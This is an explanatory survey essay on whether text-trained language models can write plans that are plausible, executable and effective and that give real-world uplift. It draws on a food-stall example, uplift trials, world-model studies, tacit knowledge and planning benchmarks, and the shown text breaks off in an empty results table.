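# Whether text-trained language models can produce actionable real-world plans

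## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and writes by making such predictions one after another. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People ask them how to set up a business, what to do about an illness or how to run an experiment, and the reply is often a plan, a list of steps towards a goal. Some governments worry that people will also ask for plans to cause serious harm, and that the plans will work. In all these cases it matters whether people can rely on the reply, but it is easy to settle for the simpler question of whether it sounds right.

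### One food stall, four claims

A harmless example is a woman in the Bassetlaw district of Nottinghamshire, England, who has £4,000 in savings and wants to sell filled flatbreads at lunchtime. She asks a model how to start, and adds that the stall has to cover its costs by the end of its third month. The reply has nine steps: a short menu, a second-hand trailer, a hygiene course, insurance, registration with the council, a pitch on the busiest shopping street, a price of £7.50, an opening day two weeks away and photographs on social media. A friend who runs a café reads the reply and finds nothing wrong with it.

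The plan is now *plausible*, meaning that a reader judges it sensible before anyone has tried it. She still cannot follow it. The official UK registration service, *Register a Food Business*, tells new businesses to register at least 28 days before they start trading, so the opening day is too early. The pitch may not be allowed either. Bassetlaw District Council prohibits trading on some streets and refers mobile food traders to its licensing department to find out which ones. The busiest shopping street could well be one of them. The council also asks for the vehicle to be registered where it is kept overnight, so she has to find storage for the trailer first, which none of the nine steps mentions.

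A plan is *executable* if she can carry out each step in the situation that the earlier steps leave behind. For example, if the trailer costs £3,900, she can no longer pay for the insurance, even though the advice to buy it was good.

Suppose she sorts all this out. She finds a cheaper trailer and somewhere to keep it, waits out the 28 days and opens on a street where the council allows trading. But the office workers there bring their lunch from home. She sells 20 flatbreads a day when she needs to sell 45, and she closes in the third month. Every step was doable and she did them all, but the plan was not *effective*, meaning that carrying it out did not achieve its goal. Her friend could not have found the fault by rereading the nine steps, because it depended on the habits of the people on that street.

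The fourth claim is that the woman does better with the model than she would have done without it, which researchers call *uplift*. The stall's success would not be enough to show this, because she could have found help elsewhere. The council's web pages explain the registration rules, other traders discuss prices in online forums, and the friend with the café knows something about lunch crowds. If she would have done just as well with their help, the plan was effective but the model made no difference to the result, though it may have saved her time.

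These claims are not strictly ordered, so a later one can hold when an earlier one fails. A plan to sell breakfast outside a bus depot from five to seven in the morning may strike most readers as odd and still make money. Uplift depends on people and their alternatives, so an adviser whose plans mostly fail can still provide it if the other available advice is worse. A single useful warning, such as to ask about the street before buying the trailer, might be enough to provide uplift.

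### Uplift in numbers

The basic definition is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the best alternative

In an invented example, two hundred people want to open a food stall. One hundred of them get a model, and the other hundred get a search engine and the usual websites. After three months, 36 stalls in the first group and 30 in the second cover their costs, so the model's uplift is 6 percentage points. A third group of one hundred people gets no help at all, not even the internet, and 12 of them succeed. Measured against this group, the same model appears to give an uplift of 24 points, but most of the extra 18 points comes from being able to look things up.

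The same results also give a ratio of 36 to 30, or 1.2. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, favour this form for harmful tasks. They divide the performance of people with a model by that of people without one, who can still use search engines and reference works. A ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it can make a small change look large. If success rises from 1 person in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the ratio is 3 and the difference is 0.2 percentage points. If nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a warning, since the model has enabled people to do something they couldn't do before.

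Organizations use the word "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, the UK AI Safety Institute uses it for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next. The guidelines prefer the neutral term "treatment effect". In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep "uplift" but call it a misnomer, because access to a model does not always improve performance.

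Uplift could be negative. North Lanarkshire Council's *Register your food business* explains that most food businesses in its part of Scotland need no licence, but that anyone who trades on the street needs a street trader's licence. A would-be stallholder there who learns from a model only that most food businesses need no licence is worse off than if she had read the council's page.

The "best alternative" is also changing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models on chemical and biological risks, points out that search engines increasingly include AI. A person who only searches the web may therefore still be reading a model's answer at the top of the page.

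### Why a fair comparison needs chance

Nobody can watch the same woman open the same stall twice, once with a model and once without. Researchers have to compare different people, and they cannot simply compare those who chose to use a model with those who did not. People who consult a model about a food stall may have more savings, more patience or more experience with paperwork, and any of these could explain why their stalls survive. A randomised controlled trial deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the model. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in savings, patience and cooking skill, and also in everything that nobody thought to measure. If one group then does better by more than luck would explain, the researchers can put the difference down to the model. (In the invented example it might well be luck: with a hundred people in each group, a gap of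 six stalls is not much to go on.)

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions for a model, cannot replace such a trial, because it scores what the model writes and involves no users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for the claims a trial can support. For the stalls, the claim would be roughly that, among first-time food traders in England, access to this model raised the share who covered their costs within three months by 6 percentage points, give or take a stated margin, compared with an ordinary web search. Claims about restaurants, experienced traders or next year's model would each need separate evidence.

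### How a language model is trained

A language model estimates how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) explains. After "register at least 28 days before", for example, a good model gives a high probability to "trading" and a very low one to "purple". When the model predicts badly, the training procedure slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This first stage of training, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge.

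*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes the development of six models in unusual detail. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. It then trained the model further on the same kind of prediction, using about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including records of models using tools step by step.

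A model that has only had this first training continues text and does not necessarily answer questions. Given the woman's request, it might produce three more questions of the same sort, as if filling in a forum page. Developers therefore train it further, using examples of instructions and good replies as well as human ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid annotators judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the second.

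An annotator who reads a nine-step plan for a food stall can judge whether the steps seem sensible, but she won't spend months running the stall to see whether they work. Her ratings therefore reward plausibility, and reward effectiveness only as far as a careful reader can recognise it from the text.

Another kind of training relies less on opinion. When a task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics or programming, a rule can compare the model's output with a reference answer and reward a match. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) contrasts this method with learning from human preferences. Developers have extended it from answers to actions. The K2 Team trained separate versions of its largest model for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each version acted in an environment such as a search engine, a closed-off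 computer or a simulated user. A program scored the outcome, and training favoured whatever had succeeded. The team then merged the versions into one model.

Here the model gets feedback on the results of its actions, but only in environments where a program can score those results quickly and repeatedly. For example, a simulated customer can complain about a refund, but does not walk past a stall because it is raining.

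### Why "text alone" is an idealisation

The models in use in 2026 have learned from more than text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists over 10 trillion tokens of text and over a billion images. It lists no video or audio, although some of the text is machine-transcribed speech. The training data also includes people's preferences between answers, conversations with users where Anthropic's terms allow it, and text generated by other models.

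What happens after training also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, distinguishes a model from the system around it, which may add web access, memory and other software. If such a system can search the web, it may find the council's 28-day rule even if the model never learned it. An agent, a model connected to tools so that it can take actions itself, might then fill in the registration form. The woman can also come back after a week of poor sales, report the figures and ask what to change.

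When a model trained on text produces a plan that works, we can ask separately what the text contributed and what later training and feedback added. The two are hard to separate even in the training data. The pretraining data for *K2-Horizon* contains roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, much of it reasoning, planning and worked solutions that no person wrote, and the models that generate such text may already have gone through feedback training. We can therefore learn little from a finished model about what text alone can teach. To study that, researchers need either models from before the later stages or comparisons that add one component at a time.

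### Two starting intuitions

Many people come to the subject already fairly sure of the answer, and they divide into two camps.

One camp holds that a model only recombines words. It has picked up that "busy street" often appears near "good pitch" in advice to traders, but it has no experience of cooking or of waiting for customers. On this view, its plans will be fluent but will fail wherever the actual street differs from the typical one. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) gives a careful version of this argument, describing language models as cultural technologies that are useful for passing on what people already know but are not innovators themselves.

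The other camp replies that the written record already contains most of the plans anyone is likely to need. People who ran food stalls, for example, left recipes, costings, rulebooks and complaints about bad locations. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) treats language as a store of cultural knowledge and practices, and accepts that new combinations of old elements are sometimes real innovations. This camp considers "it only recombines" a weak objection, since a competent trader's plan consists largely of things other traders did first.

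This dispute draws on an older argument about whether a system that has only text can get any meaning from it, but the practical disagreement is narrower. Both camps can accept that a model should do best on common, well-documented projects. They disagree about projects that depend on tacit knowledge, which practitioners have but have not written down or cannot write down, such as how the dough should feel or which corner the lunch crowd cuts across.

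Neither intuition settles whether a model provides uplift. If the plan is already in the written record, as the second holds, a patient person with a search engine can find it too, which may even count against uplift. But if a model merely rearranges what others have written, as the first holds, it could still help someone who would have given up searching.

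## What can a model learn about acting from text alone?

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the standard argument that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning (NLU stands for natural language understanding). Form is whatever an observer can record, such as marks on a page or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between an expression and something outside language, which is what the speaker wants to achieve by using it. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window open.

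Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A pure language model's training data contains expressions but no intents, and Bender and Koller argue that nobody can work out how two sets pair up after seeing only one of them. They borrow a comparison from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who wrote that a person who speaks no Chinese cannot learn the language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese.

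### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller imagine two English-speaking castaways, A and B, who live on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and it handles small talk well. One day A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for B's opinion. The octopus has never connected the words "rope" and "coconut" with any object, so it sends back praise that B often used in similar exchanges. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller write that the octopus would then give itself away, if A survived long enough to notice.

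Both of the requests that the octopus can't handle involve plans. A reply in small talk only has to fit the conversation, but advice on dealing with a bear also has to work when someone follows it.

Bender and Koller tried the bear request on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They wrote the start of a scene in which a man called Robinson shouts for help and a survivalist begins to answer, and they printed the first five continuations without picking the best. The advice in one was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. In another it was to strap the sticks to the chest and run away, and in a third to place them over the head. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave wrong numbers (seven, six, ten and five), and the other gave no number. They concluded that GPT-2 could not do the sum, and they would argue that no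 pure language model could.

That prediction did not last. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, came out in the same year, and people who tried the bear request on it soon reported sensible answers. Today's models add small numbers without trouble, and they can repeat the usual North American advice on bears, which depends on the species: fight back against a black bear, but play dead if a grizzly attacks to defend itself. (Bender and Koller did not say which kind of bear was chasing A, so their question has no single right answer.)

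However, single prompts are weak evidence in either direction. Davis and Marcus (2022) describe a larger set in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. In 2020 they ran 157 tests of everyday reasoning on GPT-3, using about 80 different examples, and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. When they repeated the exercise on the 2022 version, bizarre answers were rarer and the errors were subtler. This only partly helps someone who has to act on a plan, since a subtle error is harder to catch before it costs money. The blogger Scott Alexander also re-tested six of the prompts that the 2020 version had failed. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a re-test of this kind can only detect improvement, because it leaves out everything the older model got right.

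### What the octopus argument leaves standing

The early success of GPT-3 is better evidence of what a model can learn from text alone than the success of later models, because at its release GPT-3 had been trained only to predict text. That made it close to the "pure" model that Bender and Koller had in mind. They say their argument does not apply to systems that learn from more than form, and most current models have also learned from images, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers.

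One defence is that the octopus overheard only two people's messages, while GPT-3's training data included hunting stories and park warnings. But Bender and Koller argue that more text wouldn't help, because people keep saying new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. Their argument assumes that the octopus can only memorise. If it can also generalise from what it has seen, it may produce a useful answer to a question nobody has asked before.

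They also allow that programs trained on form alone might one day translate accurately, and they say this would show that translation does not require understanding. If every success can be explained this way, no performance could refute the claim about meaning, but then the claim can't be used to predict whether a plan will work. Their argument bears on plans only where they predict that such a system would fail a sufficiently demanding test because it cannot connect its words to the world.

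A person who asks for advice can often make that connection herself. A knows what rope and coconuts are. If the octopus had sent her a sound design for the catapult, she could have built it, even though the octopus could not have picked a coconut out of a pile of fruit. Bender and Koller treat her contribution as a sign that the octopus understands nothing, since A alone makes sense of its replies. But her knowledge may be all the grounding a plan needs. The woman with the food stall knows what a trailer is, and the adviser needs to get the relations right, for example that a trailer needs a place to stand overnight before the council will register it.

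Several replies to the octopus argument start from relations of this sort. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill propose that a concept's meaning lies largely in how it relates to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), summarizing their view, notes that people use the words "quark" and "prime number" meaningfully even though nobody has seen a quark or touched a prime number. Text is full of relations between concepts, and according to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Piantadosi and Hill infer that a model can use words meaningfully without perceiving the things they stand for.

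Mandelkern and Linzen point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) that people can talk about the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Peano without having encountered either, because they belong to a community that has long used those names. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the link between the names and what they refer to. This may well be right, but it does little to make a plan correct, because a model can refer to Bassetlaw correctly and still be wrong about where Bassetlaw allows trading.

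Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, wants to settle the question by looking inside the models for the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide. Some evidence suggests they have it. In one experiment, Patel and Pavlick found that larger language models could connect words such as "north" to positions in a simple grid world, even in layouts they had not seen before. Researchers still disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that about half of the language researchers in a 2022 survey thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

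Bender and Koller concede a point that matters more for plans than any of these replies. They argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, could not tell what a program will output if it had no record of what programs do when they run. But they accept that shared code contains unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. A model could conceivably learn from these what programs do, if its developers equipped it to recognise them. Ordinary text contains similar records. A trader who writes that she opened near the offices and sold 20 flatbreads a day has recorded an action and its result, but her record is harder to learn from because she chose the action herself.

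### Reading about actions and taking them

A written record of people's choices is subject to confounding, as is a comparison between people who chose to use a model and those who did not. If traders' forums show that stalls with an accountant survive more often, perhaps only traders who are already doing well can afford one, and the fee would make a struggling stall fail sooner. So a planner cannot infer from what happened to traders who chose to hire an accountant what will happen to this woman if she hires one.

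A model can learn more about the effects of actions from text than from a table of correlations, because people also write down explanations, experiments and regrets. For example, someone who writes "I hired an accountant too early and it nearly sank me" is making a causal claim, which a model can learn from even though it could be mistaken.

Another problem is that each token a model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) argues that a sequence model can therefore treat its own actions as evidence about the world, causing what the paper calls delusions.

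An invented example shows how this works. Half of all pitches are busy and half are quiet. Experienced traders know which kind they have, and 90% of those on busy pitches order a double batch of dough, compared with 10% of those on quiet ones. If we read in a trader's diary that she ordered double, we can infer that her pitch is probably busy:

P(busy | she ordered double) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

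Now suppose that a model is writing a plan for a pitch it has no information about, and happens to write "order a double batch". This tells us nothing about the pitch, so the probability should stay where it was:

P(busy | do(order double)) = 0.5

The "do" marks an action that someone has simply taken, as opposed to one we observe in a person who had her reasons. A model that has learned to continue traders' diaries may use the formula for observed actions when it needs the one with the "do". If busy pitches sell 60 flatbreads a day and quiet ones 20, this mistake leads it to forecast sales of 56 a day, when the correct forecast is 40. The woman in Bassetlaw needs to sell 45 a day to cover her costs, so her plan appears to work only because the model treated a line it wrote itself as evidence that the pitch is busy.

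Ortega and colleagues trace the mistake to this confusion between observing and acting, and they show that treating actions as interventions removes the mistake. This means the model should update on an action's results, such as the first day's sales, and not on the action itself. They also show that suitable training can teach a sequence model the difference.

Lampinen and colleagues are more optimistic about what a model can learn without acting. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), they trained artificial agents to imitate an expert who first experimented with a small simulated system to see which parts affected which, then used the findings to reach a goal. The agents never acted during training. When later allowed to act, they experimented in the same way and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data. Explanations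 in words helped in more complicated settings, and language models could learn the strategy from a few worked examples with explanations.

Lampinen and colleagues expect models with some training through action to develop more robust strategies, and they do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning. They also leave open whether their results would hold in more complex environments. More importantly for plans, their agents could intervene during testing, while a model that writes a nine-step plan in a single response, for a user who then leaves, has no chance to do so.

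These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because a model may learn from text how people find things out, even when the text doesn't contain the particular fact needed. No website lists how many flatbreads will sell on one street in Bassetlaw, but advice to test demand before spending money is common. A good plan from a text-trained model might therefore start with three lunchtimes of trading from a borrowed table, and leave the trailer until the woman has reported her sales. If the plan skips the trial and includes a sales figure anyway, that figure deserves little trust.

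### Taxi directions without a reliable map

Even a model with sound general knowledge has to keep track of where the earlier steps have led. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this using the streets of Manhattan, whose layout is known exactly. They took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each route became a line of text with a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "N NW NE E". They trained small models from scratch on these lines alone to predict the next turn.

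The researchers trained a separate model on each of three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes after slight changes to the street lengths, as traffic might cause, and random walks through the city. The set of random walks was much larger than the other two.

All of the models looked excellent at first. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path 97% of the time between pairs of places it had not seen together in training.

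But a legal next turn is an easy standard to meet. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are hardly ever full. They therefore added a stricter test, which they call sequence compression. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, the same onward routes are open to both, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. A model that always does so scores 1.

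They also introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue from there.

| Routes used in training | Compression score | Valid routes without detours | 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 10% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
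| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, most rides should have none. Even so, 31% of the shortest-path model's routes failed, so a single detour was often enough to make a route invalid.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's directions implied. The resulting maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers above other streets. As a check, they mislabelled turns in correct routes at the random-walk model's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that occasional mistakes alone did not explain the model's problem.

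Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute that conclusion for the random-walk model. They could read the taxi's position from the model's internal activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, and could recover most of the streets that join them. When they edited the internal position, the model chose its next turn as if the taxi were at the new intersection, which suggests that it uses this map. They attribute its errors to a signal for the current intersection that weakens in unfamiliar situations, especially late in a ride that is still far from its destination, so that the signal for another intersection can take over. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, success under severe detours rose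 from 63.1% to 71.9%.

Their defence does not extend to the models trained on shortest routes. For those models, they could reliably read off only 12.7% of intersections in one case and 17.1% in the other, and the models almost never reached their destination under severe detours. The original finding therefore holds for models trained only on efficient routes, but needs correcting for the model trained on wandering routes.

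Changes in training also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a model also trained to predict its own next internal state had a compression score of 0.71 on the random-walk data. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several turns ahead improved its compression and made it more robust to detours at a 1% detour rate.

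These small models are very different from a chatbot that has read guidebooks and traffic reports, but Vafa and colleagues also tested some large language models of the time on seating puzzles with three people and three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted different further clues for each, and its compression score was only 0.21. The best of the eight models reached 0.53. Newer models may do much better on such puzzles, but a model's correct answers in usual situations are still poor evidence of how it will handle unusual ones.

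This matters for advice because much of what people publish about projects resembles the shortest routes. Recipes, business guides and methods sections mostly describe the version that worked, in order, and leave out the mistakes. Forum threads and complaints are closer to the random walks. If the comparison holds, a text-trained model should perform better while a project goes to plan than after a setback, such as the council refusing the pitch or the trailer failing its gas inspection. Telling the model about the setback may not solve this, since the taxi models' input also included every forced turn. Planning benchmarks, which check each step of a written plan against fixed rules, test this ability more directly.

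### Knowledge that never reaches the page

Some knowledge is missing from the written record altogether. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples is cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers left, along a curve that depends on her speed and how far she is leaning. Most cyclists could not state this rule, and a beginner who memorized it would still fall off.

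Polanyi's remark covers quite different cases, which the sociologist Harry Collins separated in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Each of his categories leads to a different expectation about an adviser that has learned from text.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't, because they keep it secret, assume that everyone knows it, or have not noticed that it matters. An experienced trader may never mention that she parks facing downhill because her trailer's drain is at the front. A text-trained model will lack such details at first, but the gap should shrink as more people write about their work, and developers can pay experts to fill it. Conversation also helps, because a user can ask a model about the exact point where she is stuck, while someone writing a manual has to guess what readers already know. The hardest details to capture will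 be those that no practitioner has recognised as important, since nobody would think to write them down or ask about them.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as the feel of dough that has been kneaded enough. More text should make little difference here. A model can describe the feel, suggest exercises and perhaps diagnose a bad batch from a photograph, but the user still has to practise. The same plan could therefore work for a trained baker and be useless to a beginner, so a test in which experts read the plan, or even carry it out, may be weak evidence of what a novice would achieve with it.

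*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by living in that community. Collins gives the example of riding a bicycle in traffic. Balancing is a bodily skill, but the rider also needs a sense of what drivers in that city expect, which differs between Amsterdam and Naples and changes over time. A text-trained model should advise fairly well on customs that many people have described and badly on local or recent ones, such as an unspoken agreement among stallholders about who may sell coffee. Its advice might not indicate that anything is missing.

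Another part of Collins's work supports the case for text-trained advisers. As a sociologist, he spent years talking with physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. He and a specialist in the field then answered technical questions in writing, and most of the physicists who compared the answers could not tell which were his. Collins calls this ability interactional expertise and thinks a person can acquire it through language alone. People who have it can make sound practical judgements about work they could not do themselves, as some managers do. However, Collins learned through live conversation, in which physicists could correct him. Pretraining involves no such conversation, and later training is only a partial substitute.

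Security researchers had applied similar ideas to online instructions well before chatbots existed. In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) challenged the common belief that terrorists could train themselves from the internet, without camps or practical experience. He used the Greek terms *techne* for abstract technical knowledge, which a manual can contain, and *mētis* for practical knowledge. In his view, online material supplies *techne*, but people still have to acquire *mētis* through experience.

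Unlike the pages Kenney had in mind, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and help find mistakes. It might supply some of what Collins calls relational knowledge that a manual leaves out, but it doesn't give the user manual practice. Kenney's argument therefore still implies that a novice with a model will improve more in understanding and paperwork than in manual skill. Researchers have since tested this with novices in real laboratories.

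## Can models write plans that pass a mechanical check?

Computer scientists were working on planning decades before language models existed, and they can check a plan strictly without anyone carrying it out. They describe the situation and the available actions in a formal language. A program called a validator then follows the plan step by step until it finishes or reaches an impossible step. The result doesn't depend on how sensible the plan sounds, but the method only works for problems that someone has described completely.

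### A delivery of flour

A formal planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. The initial state lists the facts that are true at the start, and the goal lists those that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL.

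Suppose the woman with the food stall needs a sack of flour in Tuxford. The flour is in Retford and the delivery van is in Worksop. Roads connect Worksop to Retford and Retford to Tuxford, and the problem allows these actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load the flour in a town | The van and the flour are both in that town | The flour is in the van and no longer in the town |
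| Drive from one town to another | The van is in the first town, and a road connects the two | The van is in the second town and no longer in the first |
| Unload the flour in a town | The flour is in the van, and the van is in that town | The flour is in the town and no longer in the van |

A model might answer "load the flour in Retford, drive to Tuxford and unload the flour". This reads well, but a validator rejects it at the first step because the van is still in Worksop. If the plan starts with "drive from Worksop to Retford", all four steps are possible and the flour reaches Tuxford.

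Let S be the set of facts that are true at some moment. An action a is possible only if S contains all its preconditions (pre(a) ⊆ S). Taking the action changes S to (S − del(a)) ∪ add(a), where del(a) is the set of facts that a makes false and add(a) is the set of facts that it makes true. A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the final S contains the goal.

The validator in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks that it can read each action, that the action's preconditions are true at that point, and that the goal is true at the end. A plan that passes the first two checks is executable, and one that passes all three is also effective, though only in the world that the file describes. For example, if the goal is to deliver flour, the one-step plan "drive from Worksop to Retford" is executable but not effective.

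### Household plans in a simulator

In an early study, *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) measured how much plausible and executable plans can differ. They asked pretrained models, without further training, to plan 88 household tasks, such as getting a glass of milk, then ran the plans in VirtualHome, a simulated home with 42 basic actions.

The plans were scored on executability and correctness. *Executability* was the share of plans that the simulator could read and carry out without breaking common-sense rules, such as having to open the fridge before taking out the milk. *Correctness* was the share of yes answers from the ten people who read each plan and judged whether its steps would complete the task. Since they only read the plans, their answers measure plausibility.

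The largest GPT-3 model scored 78% for correctness, compared with 70% for plans that people had written, but only 8% of its plans were executable. The 70% may understate how well people plan, because they had to use a graphical tool with a fixed vocabulary, which made their plans less complete. The 8% partly reflects the simulator's limited set of actions. For example, it had no action for "microwave the chocolate milk", which a person could easily do.

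Huang and colleagues then added a correction procedure. Each time GPT-3 generated a step, a second language model replaced it with the most similar of 47,522 steps that the simulator allowed, and GPT-3 continued from the replacement. They also gave GPT-3 a sample plan for a similar task. Executability rose to 73%, but correctness fell to 66%. With Codex, a related model for writing code, executability rose from 18% to 79% and correctness fell from 65% to 55%. Correctness fell partly because some steps combined several actions, such as brushing teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste, and had no good single replacement. The procedure also ended some plans too early.

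### The case that language models can't plan

A stricter test gives the model the full rules, so that it can't fail merely because it doesn't know the simulator's vocabulary. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) used problems like those in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. They checked the answers with VAL, a standard validator. GPT-4, the best model they tested, averaged only about 12% valid plans across the problem types.

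The easiest type was Blocksworld, in which the planner restacks coloured blocks one at a time. GPT-4 solved about 35% of 600 problems with three to five blocks. The researchers also gave 50 people one of these problems each, and 39 (78%) found a valid plan. In Logistics, where trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities, GPT-4 solved 14% of the problems after seeing a worked example and 7.5% without one.

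Valmeekam and colleagues then changed the names in Blocksworld but kept the rules, so that "pick up" became "attack", for example, and "unstack" became "feast". This doesn't affect conventional planning software, which uses only the rules. Given no worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 problems with the original names and one with the new names. The researchers concluded that its successes probably came from matching familiar patterns rather than reasoning about the rules.

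GPT-4 did better when a validator, VAL, pointed out its mistakes. The researchers took 50 problems of each type that GPT-4 had failed, told it which errors VAL had found, and let it try again up to 15 times. It then solved 41 of the Blocksworld problems and 35 of the Logistics problems, but only 5 of the problems with disguised names.

The study also compared 48 people who saw GPT-4's suggested plans for a Blocksworld problem with 49 who had no help, and found no significant difference in accuracy, time or mental effort. This comparison is the study's closest test of whether a model helps people plan. However, most people can solve these problems alone, which left little room for improvement, and the suggestions came from a model that was usually wrong.

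Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, concluded from such results that language models can't plan but can help with planning. They divide planning into two jobs: knowing which actions exist and what each one requires and does, and assembling those actions into a sequence in which no step interferes with another. In their view, models do the first job fairly well, because the web describes so many actions, but can't do the second. When people ask for something like a wedding plan, which nobody intends to follow literally, they mistake general knowledge about weddings for a plan that would work as written.

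They therefore proposed that a language model should suggest plans and outside checkers should list the faults, with both steps repeated until a plan passes. They argued that the model could not act as its own checker. In one test, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them, and letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse because it failed to recognise correct ones.

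A person can be the checker, but then it is unclear whether the person or the model is doing the planning. Someone who knows what a correct plan looks like can keep prompting a model until it produces one, and may then give the model too much credit. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioner. A beginner who can't tell a good plan from a bad one will not get the same result.

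Kambhampati and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that a model that answers immediately can't be working out every problem it is given. A language model uses about the same amount of computation for each token, but some problems need far more computation than others. They acknowledged in a footnote that the argument changes if the model writes out intermediate steps. Developers soon began training models to write out such steps at length.

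### The reversal

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was an early model of this kind, often called a reasoning model. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*. The preview solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, while the best ordinary language model they tested had solved 62.6%. It solved 52.8% with disguised names and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names, although earlier models had solved almost none of these. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger Blocksworld problems, which needed at least 20 steps.

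Newer models have done much better. The 2026 version of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and conventional planners on 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight types from the 2023 planning competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem. The researchers then repeated the test with all the names replaced by random strings.

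| System | Problems solved, ordinary names | Problems solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
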